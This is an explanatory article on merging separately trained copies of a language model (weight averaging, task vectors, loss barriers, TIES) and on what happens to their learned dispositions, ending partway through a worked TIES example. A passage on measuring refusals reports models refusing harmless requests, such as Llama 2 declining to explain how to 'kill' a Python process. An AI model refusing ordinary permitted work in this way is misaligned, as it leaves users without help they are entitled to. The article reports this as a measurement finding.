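# Merging separately trained copies of an AI model and what happens to their learned dispositions

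## What does it mean to merge copies of a model, and what could happen to their dispositions?

Model merging makes one neural network out of several copies of the same network that were each trained differently. A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. A large language model, which produces text one fragment (or token) at a time, has billions of weights. Training adjusts them in many small steps, each bringing the output on some example closer to what the trainers want. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Shorter rounds of fine-tuning then adjust the same weights for a particular job or manner of answering.

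A model's weights are numbers in a file, so anyone who has the file can copy the model exactly. A developer can make ten copies and train each on different experience at the same time. The original model is the shared starting point, and a copy trained for one skill is a specialist. Developers already do this at scale. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists of 250 billion weights each, which the developers combined into one model. Most were trained for skills such as mathematics, coding and search, but there was also one each for safety, human preference and abstention, so the developers were combining tendencies as well as abilities.

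Suppose trainers take two copies of one assistant and train them separately for a month on handing out scarce goods, rewarding copy A for sharing equally and copy B for serving whoever asked first. Two families then ask for the last ten food parcels, one an hour before the other. Copy A gives each family five, while copy B gives all ten to the family that asked first. It is far from obvious what a model merged from both copies would do.

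### Ways to recombine the copies

The most literal method is an ensemble, which keeps every copy running and combines their outputs. Each copy assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the ensemble uses the weighted sum $p = \sum_i \lambda_i p_i$, where the coefficients $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. The copies only need to share a set of tokens, and their weights can differ by any amount. But an ensemble of ten copies needs ten times the computation for every answer, and the copies remain ten separate models.

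Weight averaging does produce a single model. Each of its weights is the mean of the corresponding weights in the copies:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i$$

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that merging requires no further training and that the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single copy. The copies must have the same architecture and, in nearly all practical cases, the same starting point.

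A developer can also merge copies by adding their weight changes to the shared starting point. A copy's task vector, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$, is its weights minus the starting weights, so it contains everything that the copy's separate training changed. Adding the task vectors back, scaled by $\lambda$, gives $\theta_0 + \lambda\sum_i \tau_i$. With $\lambda = 1/N$, this equals the average of the $N$ copies' weights, so Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone call the two methods equivalent "in a sense" in their conference tutorial *Model Merging*. In practice, task vectors give a developer more freedom to scale up a copy's changes, subtract them, or edit them before adding them.

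Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of the copies, which serve as its teachers and keep their weights unchanged. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and a teacher chosen for each task scores every token. This requires another round of training, during which all the teachers must stay available.

Finally, instead of merging the copies, a developer can train one model on the records of what each copy went through. This requires that the records still exist and that their owners agree to share them. It also moves the conflict between A and B into the training data, where the same request for parcels appears with two different answers, both treated as correct.

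In *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) tried all of these except task vectors on one family of specialists. The specialists were ten sets of add-on weights for Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion weights, and each set was trained on a cluster of related language tasks. The team measured the average error on 256 tasks without telling the system which task a question came from. Plain weight averaging did worse than every form of ensemble, but better than one set of add-on weights trained on the pooled tasks. A student distilled from the best ensemble did slightly better than an equal-vote ensemble and needed only the compute of one model to run. Routing, a relative of averaging in which the mixing coefficients change with each input, did best. The tasks were all skills, so the ranking may not carry over to dispositions.

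Researchers can also combine these routes. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) first merged the weights of five specialists to give the student a head start, then used the same five as the student's teachers.

### A short history

Averaging weights is much older than language models. Raffel and colleagues trace it to papers by Ruppert in 1988 and by Polyak and Juditsky in 1992, who averaged the successive states of a single training run to make it converge faster. In 1996 Utans averaged the weights of several networks to approximate an ensemble with less computation, and in 2016 McMahan and colleagues built federated learning, in which many devices train locally and a server averages the results. Stochastic weight averaging, published in 2018, brought the idea into modern deep learning by averaging checkpoints, the saved states of one run. In an article for the newsletter Interconnects,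 Morrison and a colleague describe hobbyists blending variants of the image generator Stable Diffusion by September 2022, mostly for anime, and later merging language models with a tool called mergekit. Academic work of the same period showed that an average of several fine-tuned models could beat the best of them ("model soups", 2022) and introduced task vectors, and the company Cohere built its commercial model Command A by merging. By 2026 several large developers had turned to distillation. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 as examples, the latter with more than ten teachers. In November 2026 *Branch and Consolidate* reported merging the weights of six specialists and then distilling the specialists into one student, with a recovery rate of 97.0%, meaning that the combined model kept that share of the specialists'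 average improvement in skills over their shared starting point.

### Dispositions, skills and memories

A disposition is a stable tendency to act or choose in a certain way, such as refusing harmful requests or preferring honesty to flattery. Psychologists have long used the word for people, and Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. Other researchers use "propensity" to mean much the same thing.

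The contrast with skill has a precise form in Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In the standard model of test-taking, the chance of success on an item is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the item's difficulty, $a$ the sharpness of the transition, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a tendency they multiply two such curves,

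$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

which makes a hill: success is likely only while $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. Their example offers \$10 for certain, \$30 with a 50% chance, or \$500 with a 1% chance. The middle option is worth most on average (\$15, against \$10 and \$5). A reckless chooser misses it by going for the \$500 and a timid one by taking the \$10.

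*PropensityBench* (2025), a test of what models would do if given dangerous tools, found that their general capability was largely independent of their disposition to behave safely under pressure.

A disposition also differs from a memory of an event. Copy B might be able to report that a certain family came at nine o'clock on a certain day, and we can check that report against the facts. Its habit of serving whoever comes first extends to families it has never met, and could outlast every memory of the episodes that produced it. The distinction matters for merging because one model can hold two skills, such as French and algebra, or two memories, but it cannot divide the same ten parcels both equally and by first come, first served. There is also no answer key for deciding which rule it should follow.

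### How researchers measure dispositions

Questionnaires are the simplest instrument. The researcher presents statements about conduct and the model rates how well each describes it, but these ratings predict little about its behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits peculiar to language models, such as needless disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The self-descriptions were very consistent, but their average correlation with the ratings that 151 people gave to the models' actual answers was 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For caution, the trait people rated most reliably, the correlation was slightly negative. Taubenfeld and colleagues found the same gap in the 25 models they tested, all of which rated themselves as low in impulsiveness while most recommended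 the impulsive course more than half the time. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), however, found that a fine-grained questionnaire predicted models' behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs, provided the questionnaire and the behavioural test took place in the same session. Across separate sessions, the questionnaire no longer predicted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but still predicted whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

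A merged model that refuses more often than its parents has not necessarily kept their caution, because it may be refusing harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 41% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark but complied with 12% of the harmful ones. Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which just means stopping a program. Wording also affects refusals. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) introduced about 10,000 prompts to test whether models accept one phrasing of a harmless request and reject a close paraphrase.

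In forced-choice tests, the model must pick from a fixed set of options. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, provide such items for 28 tendencies, including altruism, cooperativeness and competitiveness. Cooperativeness and competitiveness have separate scales because an agent can be high on both. This battery is probably the closest existing test to what the parcels example needs. But answers can shift with the order, wording and labels of the options, so *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes presenting every pair of options to each model in both orders and with four wordings. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports large inconsistencies that depend on how the question is asked.

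A model's choices may be consistent and still not affect anything else it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used each of seven models' choices to infer how it ranked outcomes, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then told the models that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Work done for a high-ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51% of the time, which is about chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 77% of its comparisons.

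The most realistic method is to let the model answer freely and have a judge classify the answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues turned questionnaire items into 2,262 everyday dilemmas with two opposed courses of action, told the models to commit to one, and had another language model judge which course each answer recommended. The judge made no mistakes in 100 cases checked by hand. Judges do worse when the question is vaguer. In Hasan and Biswas's study, two judge models agreed almost perfectly on needless refusals (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.36). The judges Contreras used rated verbosity largely by word count.

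Two further difficulties in measuring dispositions become acute after a merge. First, merging can damage general ability, so a model may fail to share equally because it can no longer divide ten by two, even if it still prefers equality. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use easy test items for this reason. They also warn against reducing behaviour to one summary score. A merged model that shares equally in half of all tests may be choosing at random each time, or it may share equally at the food bank and serve people in order of arrival at the clinic. Only repeated sampling within each situation can distinguish these cases.

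### Five things that could happen

If merging A and B produces a functioning assistant, it could handle the ten parcels in any of five ways.

- A blend. The merged model gives seven parcels to the first family and three to the second, or splits equally on some occasions and serves the first comer on others.
- One dominates. It always serves the first comer, as if copy A had never existed.
- Both fade. It goes back to whatever the shared starting point did, perhaps asking the user to decide.
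- Each survives in its own context. It shares food equally and books clinic appointments in order of arrival.
- Something neither parent did. It gives everything to the family that asked last, or refuses to hand out parcels at all.

One known cause of fading is interference, in which a learned behaviour is lost because another copy's changes act on the same weights or internal features. *Personality Vector* (2025) found that task vectors for different personality traits overlapped substantially, and that merged models followed their intended traits less closely unless the researchers first deleted a random part of the weight changes.

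Some of these outcomes are more likely than others, depending on how the copies are combined. An ensemble blends the copies' behavior by averaging their output probabilities. If copy A gives a probability of 0.9 to the token that begins an equal split and copy B gives it 0.1, an equally weighted ensemble gives it 0.5. Routing, and distillation with a different teacher for each task, tend to keep each habit in its own context, at least where the contexts are easy to tell apart. Averaging weights is less predictable because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. The model halfway between A and B could behave like a compromise, like either parent, or like a broken model that produces no sensible text.

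## Why can the weights of separately trained copies be averaged at all?

The midpoint between two good sets of weights can be useless, and a network with two internal units is enough to show this. Each unit multiplies the input $x$ by a weight and then applies the function relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two results:

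$$f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 x) + v_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_2 x)$$

Let network A have $w = (1, -1)$ and $v = (1, -1)$. It computes $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x)$, which equals $x$. The first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Network B is the same network with its units swapped, so $w = (-1, 1)$ and $v = (-1, 1)$, and it also computes $x$. But averaging A and B makes every weight zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from A to B, the output is $(1-2\alpha)^2 x$, so moving a tenth of the way shrinks the output by 36%. An ensemble that averages the outputs of A and B would still compute $x$.

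Two networks can differ only in the order of their units. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ possible orders (over 3.6 million for ten units), and changing the order doesn't affect what the network computes as long as each unit's connecting weights move with it. Two networks trained from different random weights will almost never end up with the same order, so averaging them mixes unrelated units.

### How a shared starting point keeps units matched

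Copies of a trained model begin with their units in the same order. Each unit already has a function, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to give it a different one. Suppose two copies start as network A. Further training raises $w_1$ to 1.2 in one copy, which makes its response to positive inputs steeper. In the other, it changes $v_2$ to −0.8, which makes the response to negative inputs flatter. The averaged network still works and keeps half of each change, with a slope of 1.1 for positive inputs and 0.9 for negative ones.

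Copies that start from the same random weights can't always be averaged successfully. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reviews the experiments that showed this. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from identical random weights on the same images in a different order. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the average of the two did no better than guessing. When the two networks shared the first part of their training before splitting, averaging did not reduce accuracy. Presumably units with random weights have not yet specialised, so small differences in the data can push them towards different functions. Neyshabur and colleagues then found that the average of models fine-tuned from one pretrained network was no less accurate than the models themselves.

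### Measuring the loss barrier

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are on some set of examples. Write $\ell(\theta)$ for the loss of a model with weights $\theta$. The points on the straight line between two models are $\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\theta_A + \alpha\theta_B$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the corresponding mix of the parents' losses:

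$$B = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\big[\,\ell(\theta_\alpha) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta_A) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta_B)\,\big]$$

Two models with similar losses and a barrier near zero have linear mode connectivity ("mode" here means a trained solution). In the swapped-units example, if the loss is the squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, both parents have a loss of 0 and the midpoint has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. Some researchers use a slightly different baseline. Song and Zheng, for instance, subtract the worse parent's loss, which gives a lower barrier when the parents' losses differ.

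Work published in 2018 showed that curved paths of low loss usually connect independently trained networks. Those paths do not help with averaging, because the average of two networks' weights lies on the straight line between them.

### A bound on the midpoint's loss

If the loss surface does not curve too sharply, the midpoint of two nearby models cannot be much worse than its parents. A loss is $L$-smooth if its gradient (its slope in every direction) changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. It follows that for any two points $m$ and $\theta$,

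$$\ell(\theta) \ge \ell(m) + \nabla\ell(m)\cdot(\theta - m) - \tfrac{L}{2}\|\theta - m\|^2.$$

Let $m$ be the midpoint and $d = \theta_A - \theta_B$, so that $\theta_A = m + d/2$ and $\theta_B = m - d/2$. Applying the inequality to each parent gives

$$\ell(\theta_A) \ge \ell(m) + \tfrac12\nabla\ell(m)\cdot d - \tfrac{L}{8}\|d\|^2,$$
$$\ell(\theta_B) \ge \ell(m) - \tfrac12\nabla\ell(m)\cdot d - \tfrac{L}{8}\|d\|^2.$$

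Averaging the two lines cancels the gradient terms and leaves

$$\ell(m) \le \tfrac12\big(\ell(\theta_A) + \ell(\theta_B)\big) + \tfrac{L}{8}\|\theta_A - \theta_B\|^2.$$

Song and Zheng state this bound for models that have finished training, where the gradient is close to zero, but the derivation does not need that assumption. By the same argument, the loss of the average of $N$ copies exceeds their mean loss by at most $L/2$ times their mean squared distance from the average.

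The bound explains why it helps for copies to stay close to their shared starting point and why long separate training is risky, but it is much less useful for prediction. Nobody knows $L$ for a large model, and the bound assumes the worst curvature everywhere. It also depends on the distance between weights, which can be large for two networks that behave identically, such as the pair with swapped units. And it limits only how far the midpoint's performance can fall below the two copies' average, which may itself be poor. If copy A is excellent at algebra and copy B is terrible at it, a mediocre merged model satisfies the bound.

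### Model soups

Averaging separately fine-tuned models became common practice after the *Model soups* study. At the time, developers typically fine-tuned a pretrained model many times with different settings, kept the version that did best on held-out data, and discarded the rest. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the versions' weights instead. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, 72 times on ImageNet with randomly chosen learning rates (the size of each training step), training lengths and other settings.

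The two main kinds of average were a uniform soup, which includes every model, and a greedy soup. The greedy soup starts with the model that is most accurate on held-out images, then tries the others from most to least accurate, keeping each one only if it does not lower the averaged model's accuracy. It kept five of the 72 models.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on five shifted test sets (%) |
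|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble of all 72 | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The shifted test sets contain sketches, unusual photographs and other images unlike those used in training. The soups' advantage was much larger there than on ordinary ImageNet images. A greedy soup of 14 of the 58 versions of a much larger vision model reached 90.94%, a record at the time, while the version that had done best on held-out data reached 90.72%. Results on text were weaker. On four language tasks, the greedy soup of versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, gained 0.7 and 0.5 points on two and nothing on the other two. Some pairs of models, mainly those trained with high learning rates, had barriers between them, which is why the uniform soup could do worse than the best single model.

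Wortsman and colleagues also worked out when a soup should match an ensemble of the same two models. Leaving out a calibration factor, their approximation is

$$\ell_{\text{soup}} - \ell_{\text{ensemble}} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2 \ell_{\text{soup}}}{d\alpha^2} + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\Delta f(x)\big]\right).$$

The first term is the curvature of the loss along the line, and it favours the soup when the line crosses the bottom of a bowl-shaped region of the loss. The second depends on how much $\Delta f$, the difference between the two parents' scores for each possible answer, varies across the answers to which the soup gives high probability. It always favours the ensemble, but it is small when the parents' scores are similar or when the soup puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Copies with opposed dispositions give very different scores, and their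 soup may well spread its probability over several answers, so it could do much worse than an ensemble. The approximation holds only when the outputs change almost linearly along the line.

Each of these soups combined models trained for the same task, so the study was about improving one skill. Later work extended averaging to models trained on different data. Raffel and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Gueta and colleagues, which found that language models fine-tuned on different datasets for the same kind of task also end up close together in weight space. Raffel and colleagues also report that as the number of tasks grows, merged models fall further behind a model trained on all the tasks together, although the gap is smaller for larger models.

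The greedy recipe is harder to use for dispositions. It needs a score to measure whether adding each copy made the average better, and trainers who disagree about how to share out food parcels will not agree on which score to use.

### Matching networks trained from scratch

If the order of the units were the only obstacle, reordering one network to match the other would remove it. In the two-unit example, swapping B's units back makes it identical to A, so the average works perfectly. In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering is generally enough to make averaging work for networks trained by the standard method. The following year Ainsworth and colleagues published Git Re-Basin, a set of algorithms for finding the right order. One of them, weight matching, reorders B's units layer by layer to make their incoming and outgoing weights as similar as possible to A's. Another,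 activation matching, runs both networks on the same examples and pairs the units that respond alike.

Reordering worked only for some networks. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) note in *BUMP* that Git Re-Basin succeeded only in networks with a particular kind of internal normalisation and 16 to 32 times the usual width. Later work removed the first restriction, but in the *BUMP* tests on image classifiers of normal and double width, large barriers remained after matching. The tests also showed that in networks 16 times the usual width, moving a model's weights 10% of the way towards those of a separately trained, matched model raised its accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving them the same fraction of the way towards random weights at the same distance had no effect, so the gain came from the other model's training.

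Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have other symmetries. In some parts of a transformer, a developer can rotate the internal coordinate system and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing the output. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, searched for the rotations and reorderings that gave the lowest loss on the line between two models. For small image transformers trained from scratch, the barrier fell from 1.69 to 0.00. For two small language models, it fell from 4.35 to 0.41, but only to 1.58 when they used only reorderings along the model's main internal pathway.

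Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied a similar method to much larger models and transformed both parents instead of one. For two independently trained versions of Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, the barrier fell from 4.60 to 0.23. Because the loss is logarithmic, this means the midpoint's uncertainty about the next token fell from about 100 times that of its parents to about 1.26 times. The method worked less well on a pair of OLMo models with 7 billion weights, whose barrier fell from 8.10 to 1.53.

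But a low barrier did not preserve the models' skills. The matched Pythia-1B midpoint answered 64.4% of questions correctly on SciQ, a science quiz, against 83.9% for the original model. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 37.2% against 56.7%. Li and Shen attribute the shortfall partly to a small training budget with no examples of such tasks. Their barrier figures may also be too low, because they chose the transformations and measured the barrier using different text from the same collection of Wikipedia articles, WikiText. A mix of 10% one model and 90% the other predicted WikiText better than either original.

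Symmetries don't cause every barrier. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that in narrow enough networks, two training algorithms can reach perfect solutions in separate regions, with higher loss on every path between them.

### Barriers between models with different strategies

Two models can do equally well on an ordinary test while following different rules that give different answers in unfamiliar cases. Such a rule is closer than a test score to a disposition like a preference for honesty or fairness, though it is not quite one. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which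 set the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small output layer.

The copies performed similarly on ordinary examples. The researchers then used a test designed to catch shortcuts, with pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". Some copies wrongly judged that the second sentence follows from the first, because the two share most of their words, while others took the grammar into account. Juneja and colleagues compared the five best and five worst copies on this test. Good copies were linearly connected to each other, and so were bad ones, but there tended to be a barrier between a good copy and a bad one, even in the loss on ordinary examples. They found a similar split in models trained to recognise paraphrases.

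A shared pretrained start does not guarantee that copies can be averaged. Unit matching did not help, because the algorithm could not find a better order for the units than the one they were already in. Copies near the middle of either group moved deeper into it as training continued. The two groups also differed somewhat in their ordinary test scores, so strategy may not be the only difference between them. Averaging could also change behaviour within a group. Mixtures of two word-matching copies had a lower loss on the trick sentences than the original copies, although their accuracy did not consistently improve.

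In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained some networks on photographs with an added small box whose position indicated the correct label, and others on unmarked photographs. The first group relied on the box, while the second had to use the objects. The researchers found no straight low-loss path between the two kinds of network, even after reordering the units, but they easily found curved ones.

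Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models cannot be linearly connected, even after accounting for symmetries, they must rely on different features. This does not imply that connected models rely on the same features. Song and Zheng's survey states the finding that way, but Lubana and colleagues explicitly allow for connected models that work differently. A simple counterexample is a system of linear equations, where every point on the straight line between two exact solutions is also an exact solution, even if the two solutions use different features.

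Their fine-tuning experiment is probably more relevant to copies of one model. They took networks trained on images, 60% of which contained the telltale box, and fine-tuned them on 2,500 unmarked images. With small or moderate learning rates, the fine-tuned networks generally stayed linearly connected to the originals and kept relying on the box. At a moderate learning rate, accuracy was 75.7% on unmarked images but 23.6% when the box was in a random place. When the researchers replaced the photograph but kept the box, the network still gave the answer the box indicated 83.4% of the time. A different training method that deliberately created a barrier between the new network and the old one reduced that figure to 8.75%, about what guessing would give.

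This suggests that copies may be easy to average because their separate training changed them very little, in which case the average keeps whatever faults they all inherited. Training that changes a copy's habits more deeply may also move the copy out of the region where averaging works. The evidence for this trade-off comes from image classifiers and small text classifiers, and nobody has shown that it holds for the values of a modern assistant.

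### What low loss between language models leaves open

Most tests on newer language models find smooth changes along the straight line between the weights of models that share a pretrained ancestor. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes 36 mixtures of Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, another chat model built on it. The probabilities these mixtures assigned to a set of texts changed continuously with the weights. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) reports smooth changes in both loss and accuracy between base models and further-trained versions, after distillation into smaller students. The shape of the loss curve depended on the test text, because base, instruction-following and reasoning models each do best on different material. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) relies on linear connectivity to justify mixing an instruction-following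 model with one trained to reason at length.

These models differ in disposition, since a chat model has learned conversational habits that its base model lacks. But the tests measured text probabilities and task performance, and those results can be good even if a particular disposition changes or disappears.

In the food parcel example, suppose copy A splits the parcels equally with probability 0.9 and copy B with probability 0.1, and that each otherwise serves the first comer. On a test that counts the equal split as correct, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of splitting equally, which is 0.11 for A and 2.30 for B, with a mean of 1.20. A midpoint model has no barrier on this test if its loss is 1.20 or less, which only requires it to split equally at least 30% of the time. A second test that counts first come, first served as correct requires it to serve the first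 comer at least 30% of the time. A model could therefore pass both tests while splitting equally anywhere from 30% to 70% of the time. If half the test cases come from a food bank and half from a clinic, a model that behaves exactly like A at the food bank and like B at the clinic also passes both. If researchers measure the loss only on general text, where such decisions are rare, even a model that always behaves like one parent could pass.

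Safety training may be especially easy to miss in this way. Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an aligned model sits in a "safety basin", a region of weights where it continues to behave safely. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on their work, says that models usually lose capability gradually during fine-tuning but can lose safety suddenly. *AsFT* (2025) argues that the basin is narrow and that its width depends on the direction in which the weights move. Even if two copies are inside such a region, their midpoint may not be, because the region could curve around an unsafe area between them.

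## How are the changes made by different copies added, subtracted and reconciled?

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that simple arithmetic on copies' task vectors changes a model's behaviour in fairly predictable ways. Every edit has the form

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{new}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a scale that the developer chooses using held-out data. Setting $\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau_A$ and $\lambda = 1$ gives back copy A, and a smaller $\lambda$ gives a weaker version of it. The developer can also add two copies' changes ($\tau_A + \tau_B$) or subtract one copy's changes from the starting point ($-\tau_A$).

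Ilharco and colleagues tested addition by training eight copies of CLIP, each on a different image task, including reading digits, recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite photographs. Merging two copies kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy each copy had on its own task, and merging all eight kept 91.2%.

Their main test of subtraction targeted a disposition to produce toxic text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, on toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced toxic outputs only to 1.8%. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered.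 Subtraction worked less well in GPT-2 Small, where toxic outputs fell from 3.7% to 2.5%.

*Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have since used subtraction against untruthfulness, social bias and hallucination. But subtraction works less well when a model already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that this is because further training on the behaviour changes such a model little, so the task vector is a poor guide to which direction leads away from the behaviour.

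### What survives averaging and what survives adding

Copies of one model usually learn some of the same things. Suppose that copy $i$ changes by $\tau_i = s + u_i$, where $s$ is a change common to all $N$ copies and $u_i$ is specific to that copy. Averaging the copies gives a total change of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \tau_i = s + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i,$$

while adding their task vectors gives

$$\sum_i \tau_i = Ns + \sum_i u_i.$$

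Averaging the changes from $N$ copies preserves a change that all of them made but shrinks a change that only one made to $1/N$ of its size. Adding the changes avoids this shrinkage but counts the shared change $N$ times.

Imagine that ten copies of an assistant each work in a different shop. All of them learn to admit when they are unsure, and each learns its own shop's returns policy.

| Scale $\lambda$ on the sum | Admitting uncertainty | Each returns policy |
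|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the average) | 1 × | 0.1 × |
| 0.3 | 3 × | 0.3 × |
| 1 (plain sum) | 10 × | 1 × |

No choice of $\lambda$ keeps both the common lesson and the individual lessons at full strength, because the common lesson always counts ten times as much as an individual one. Overcounting may be especially harmful for dispositions, since a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. For example, an assistant meant to express doubt somewhat more often might express doubt about everything if the change were ten times as large as intended.

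Subtracting the surplus copies of the shared change $s$ gives $\sum_i \tau_i - (N-1)s$, which would keep every lesson exactly once, but the developer would need to know $s$. Using the average task vector as an estimate of $s$ doesn't help, because the formula then returns the average. The developer could instead estimate $s$ by training an extra copy only on the experience that all the shops share.

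Applying a tenth of a weight change doesn't necessarily produce a tenth of the change in behaviour. Suppose a copy's training raises the probability of some choice from 0.1 to 0.9, and that the log-odds of the choice, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, change in proportion to the weights. A tenth of the weight change then raises the probability only to about 0.15. In practice, scaled-down changes can keep more of their effect than this. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports that adding four specialists' task vectors at a scale of 0.25, which averages them, kept 52% of the specialists' gains in four skills. Randomly deleting 90% of each vector's changes and adding the rest at full scale, which shrinks the sum to about a tenth on average, kept 22%. Both figures are roughly twice what proportional scaling would give if the specialists had nothing in common. Adding the complete vectors at full scale reduced general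 accuracy.

### Interference

Lessons don't always add up as they do in the algebra above, because copies can change the same weights in incompatible ways. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways averaging loses information. If a weight matters a lot to one copy but little to the others, averaging dilutes the important change with small, irrelevant ones. Changes can also cancel when training raises a weight in one copy and lowers it in another.

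Redundant and conflicting changes are both common. When Yadav and colleagues kept only the largest 20% of the changes in each of eleven task vectors and reset the rest, the copies performed about as well as before. Most of the changes were therefore redundant, at least for the skills tested. Even among the large changes, some had opposite signs when only two copies were compared, and these conflicts became more frequent as the number of copies grew.

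Task vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular (their cosine similarity is near zero). Ilharco and colleagues speculated that this is why they can be added with little interference. But perpendicular vectors can still conflict. Suppose two copies change a pair of weights by $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. These vectors are exactly perpendicular, because the agreement on the first weight offsets the disagreement on the second. Their sum is $(2, 0)$, which doubles the first change and erases the second. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) found a similar pattern in real models, where pairs of task vectors that were nearly perpendicular overall often pointed in similar directions in some layers and in opposing directions in others.

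Copies can interfere even if they change different weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, both of which start at 1. Copy A raises $w_1$ to 2 and copy B raises $w_2$ to 2, so each copy doubles its input. If these effects added up, the merged network would triple the input, but it quadruples the input because the two changes interact.

Finding that two changes are nearly perpendicular is also weak evidence in itself, because unrelated changes almost always look perpendicular. In a space with a billion dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.00003.

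### TIES: trim, elect a sign, average what agrees

Yadav and colleagues designed the merging method TIES to deal with both kinds of loss. The following example applies it to three copies of a model with three weights. The top rows show each copy's changes, and the bottom rows show two ways of combining them.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | +0.9 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Copy B | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
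| Copy C | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Plain average | +0.07 | +0.20 | +0.33 |
| TIES | +0.90 | +0.60 | +0.45 |

1. **Trim.** Keep only the largest changes in each copy and set the others to zero. The standard recipe keeps the top 20%, but here we keep two out of three. This removes the changes of 0.1 in each copy.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total. For weight 1 the total is $0.9 - 0.4 - 0.3 = +0.2$, so the elected sign is positive. The copies do not disagree about the other two weights.
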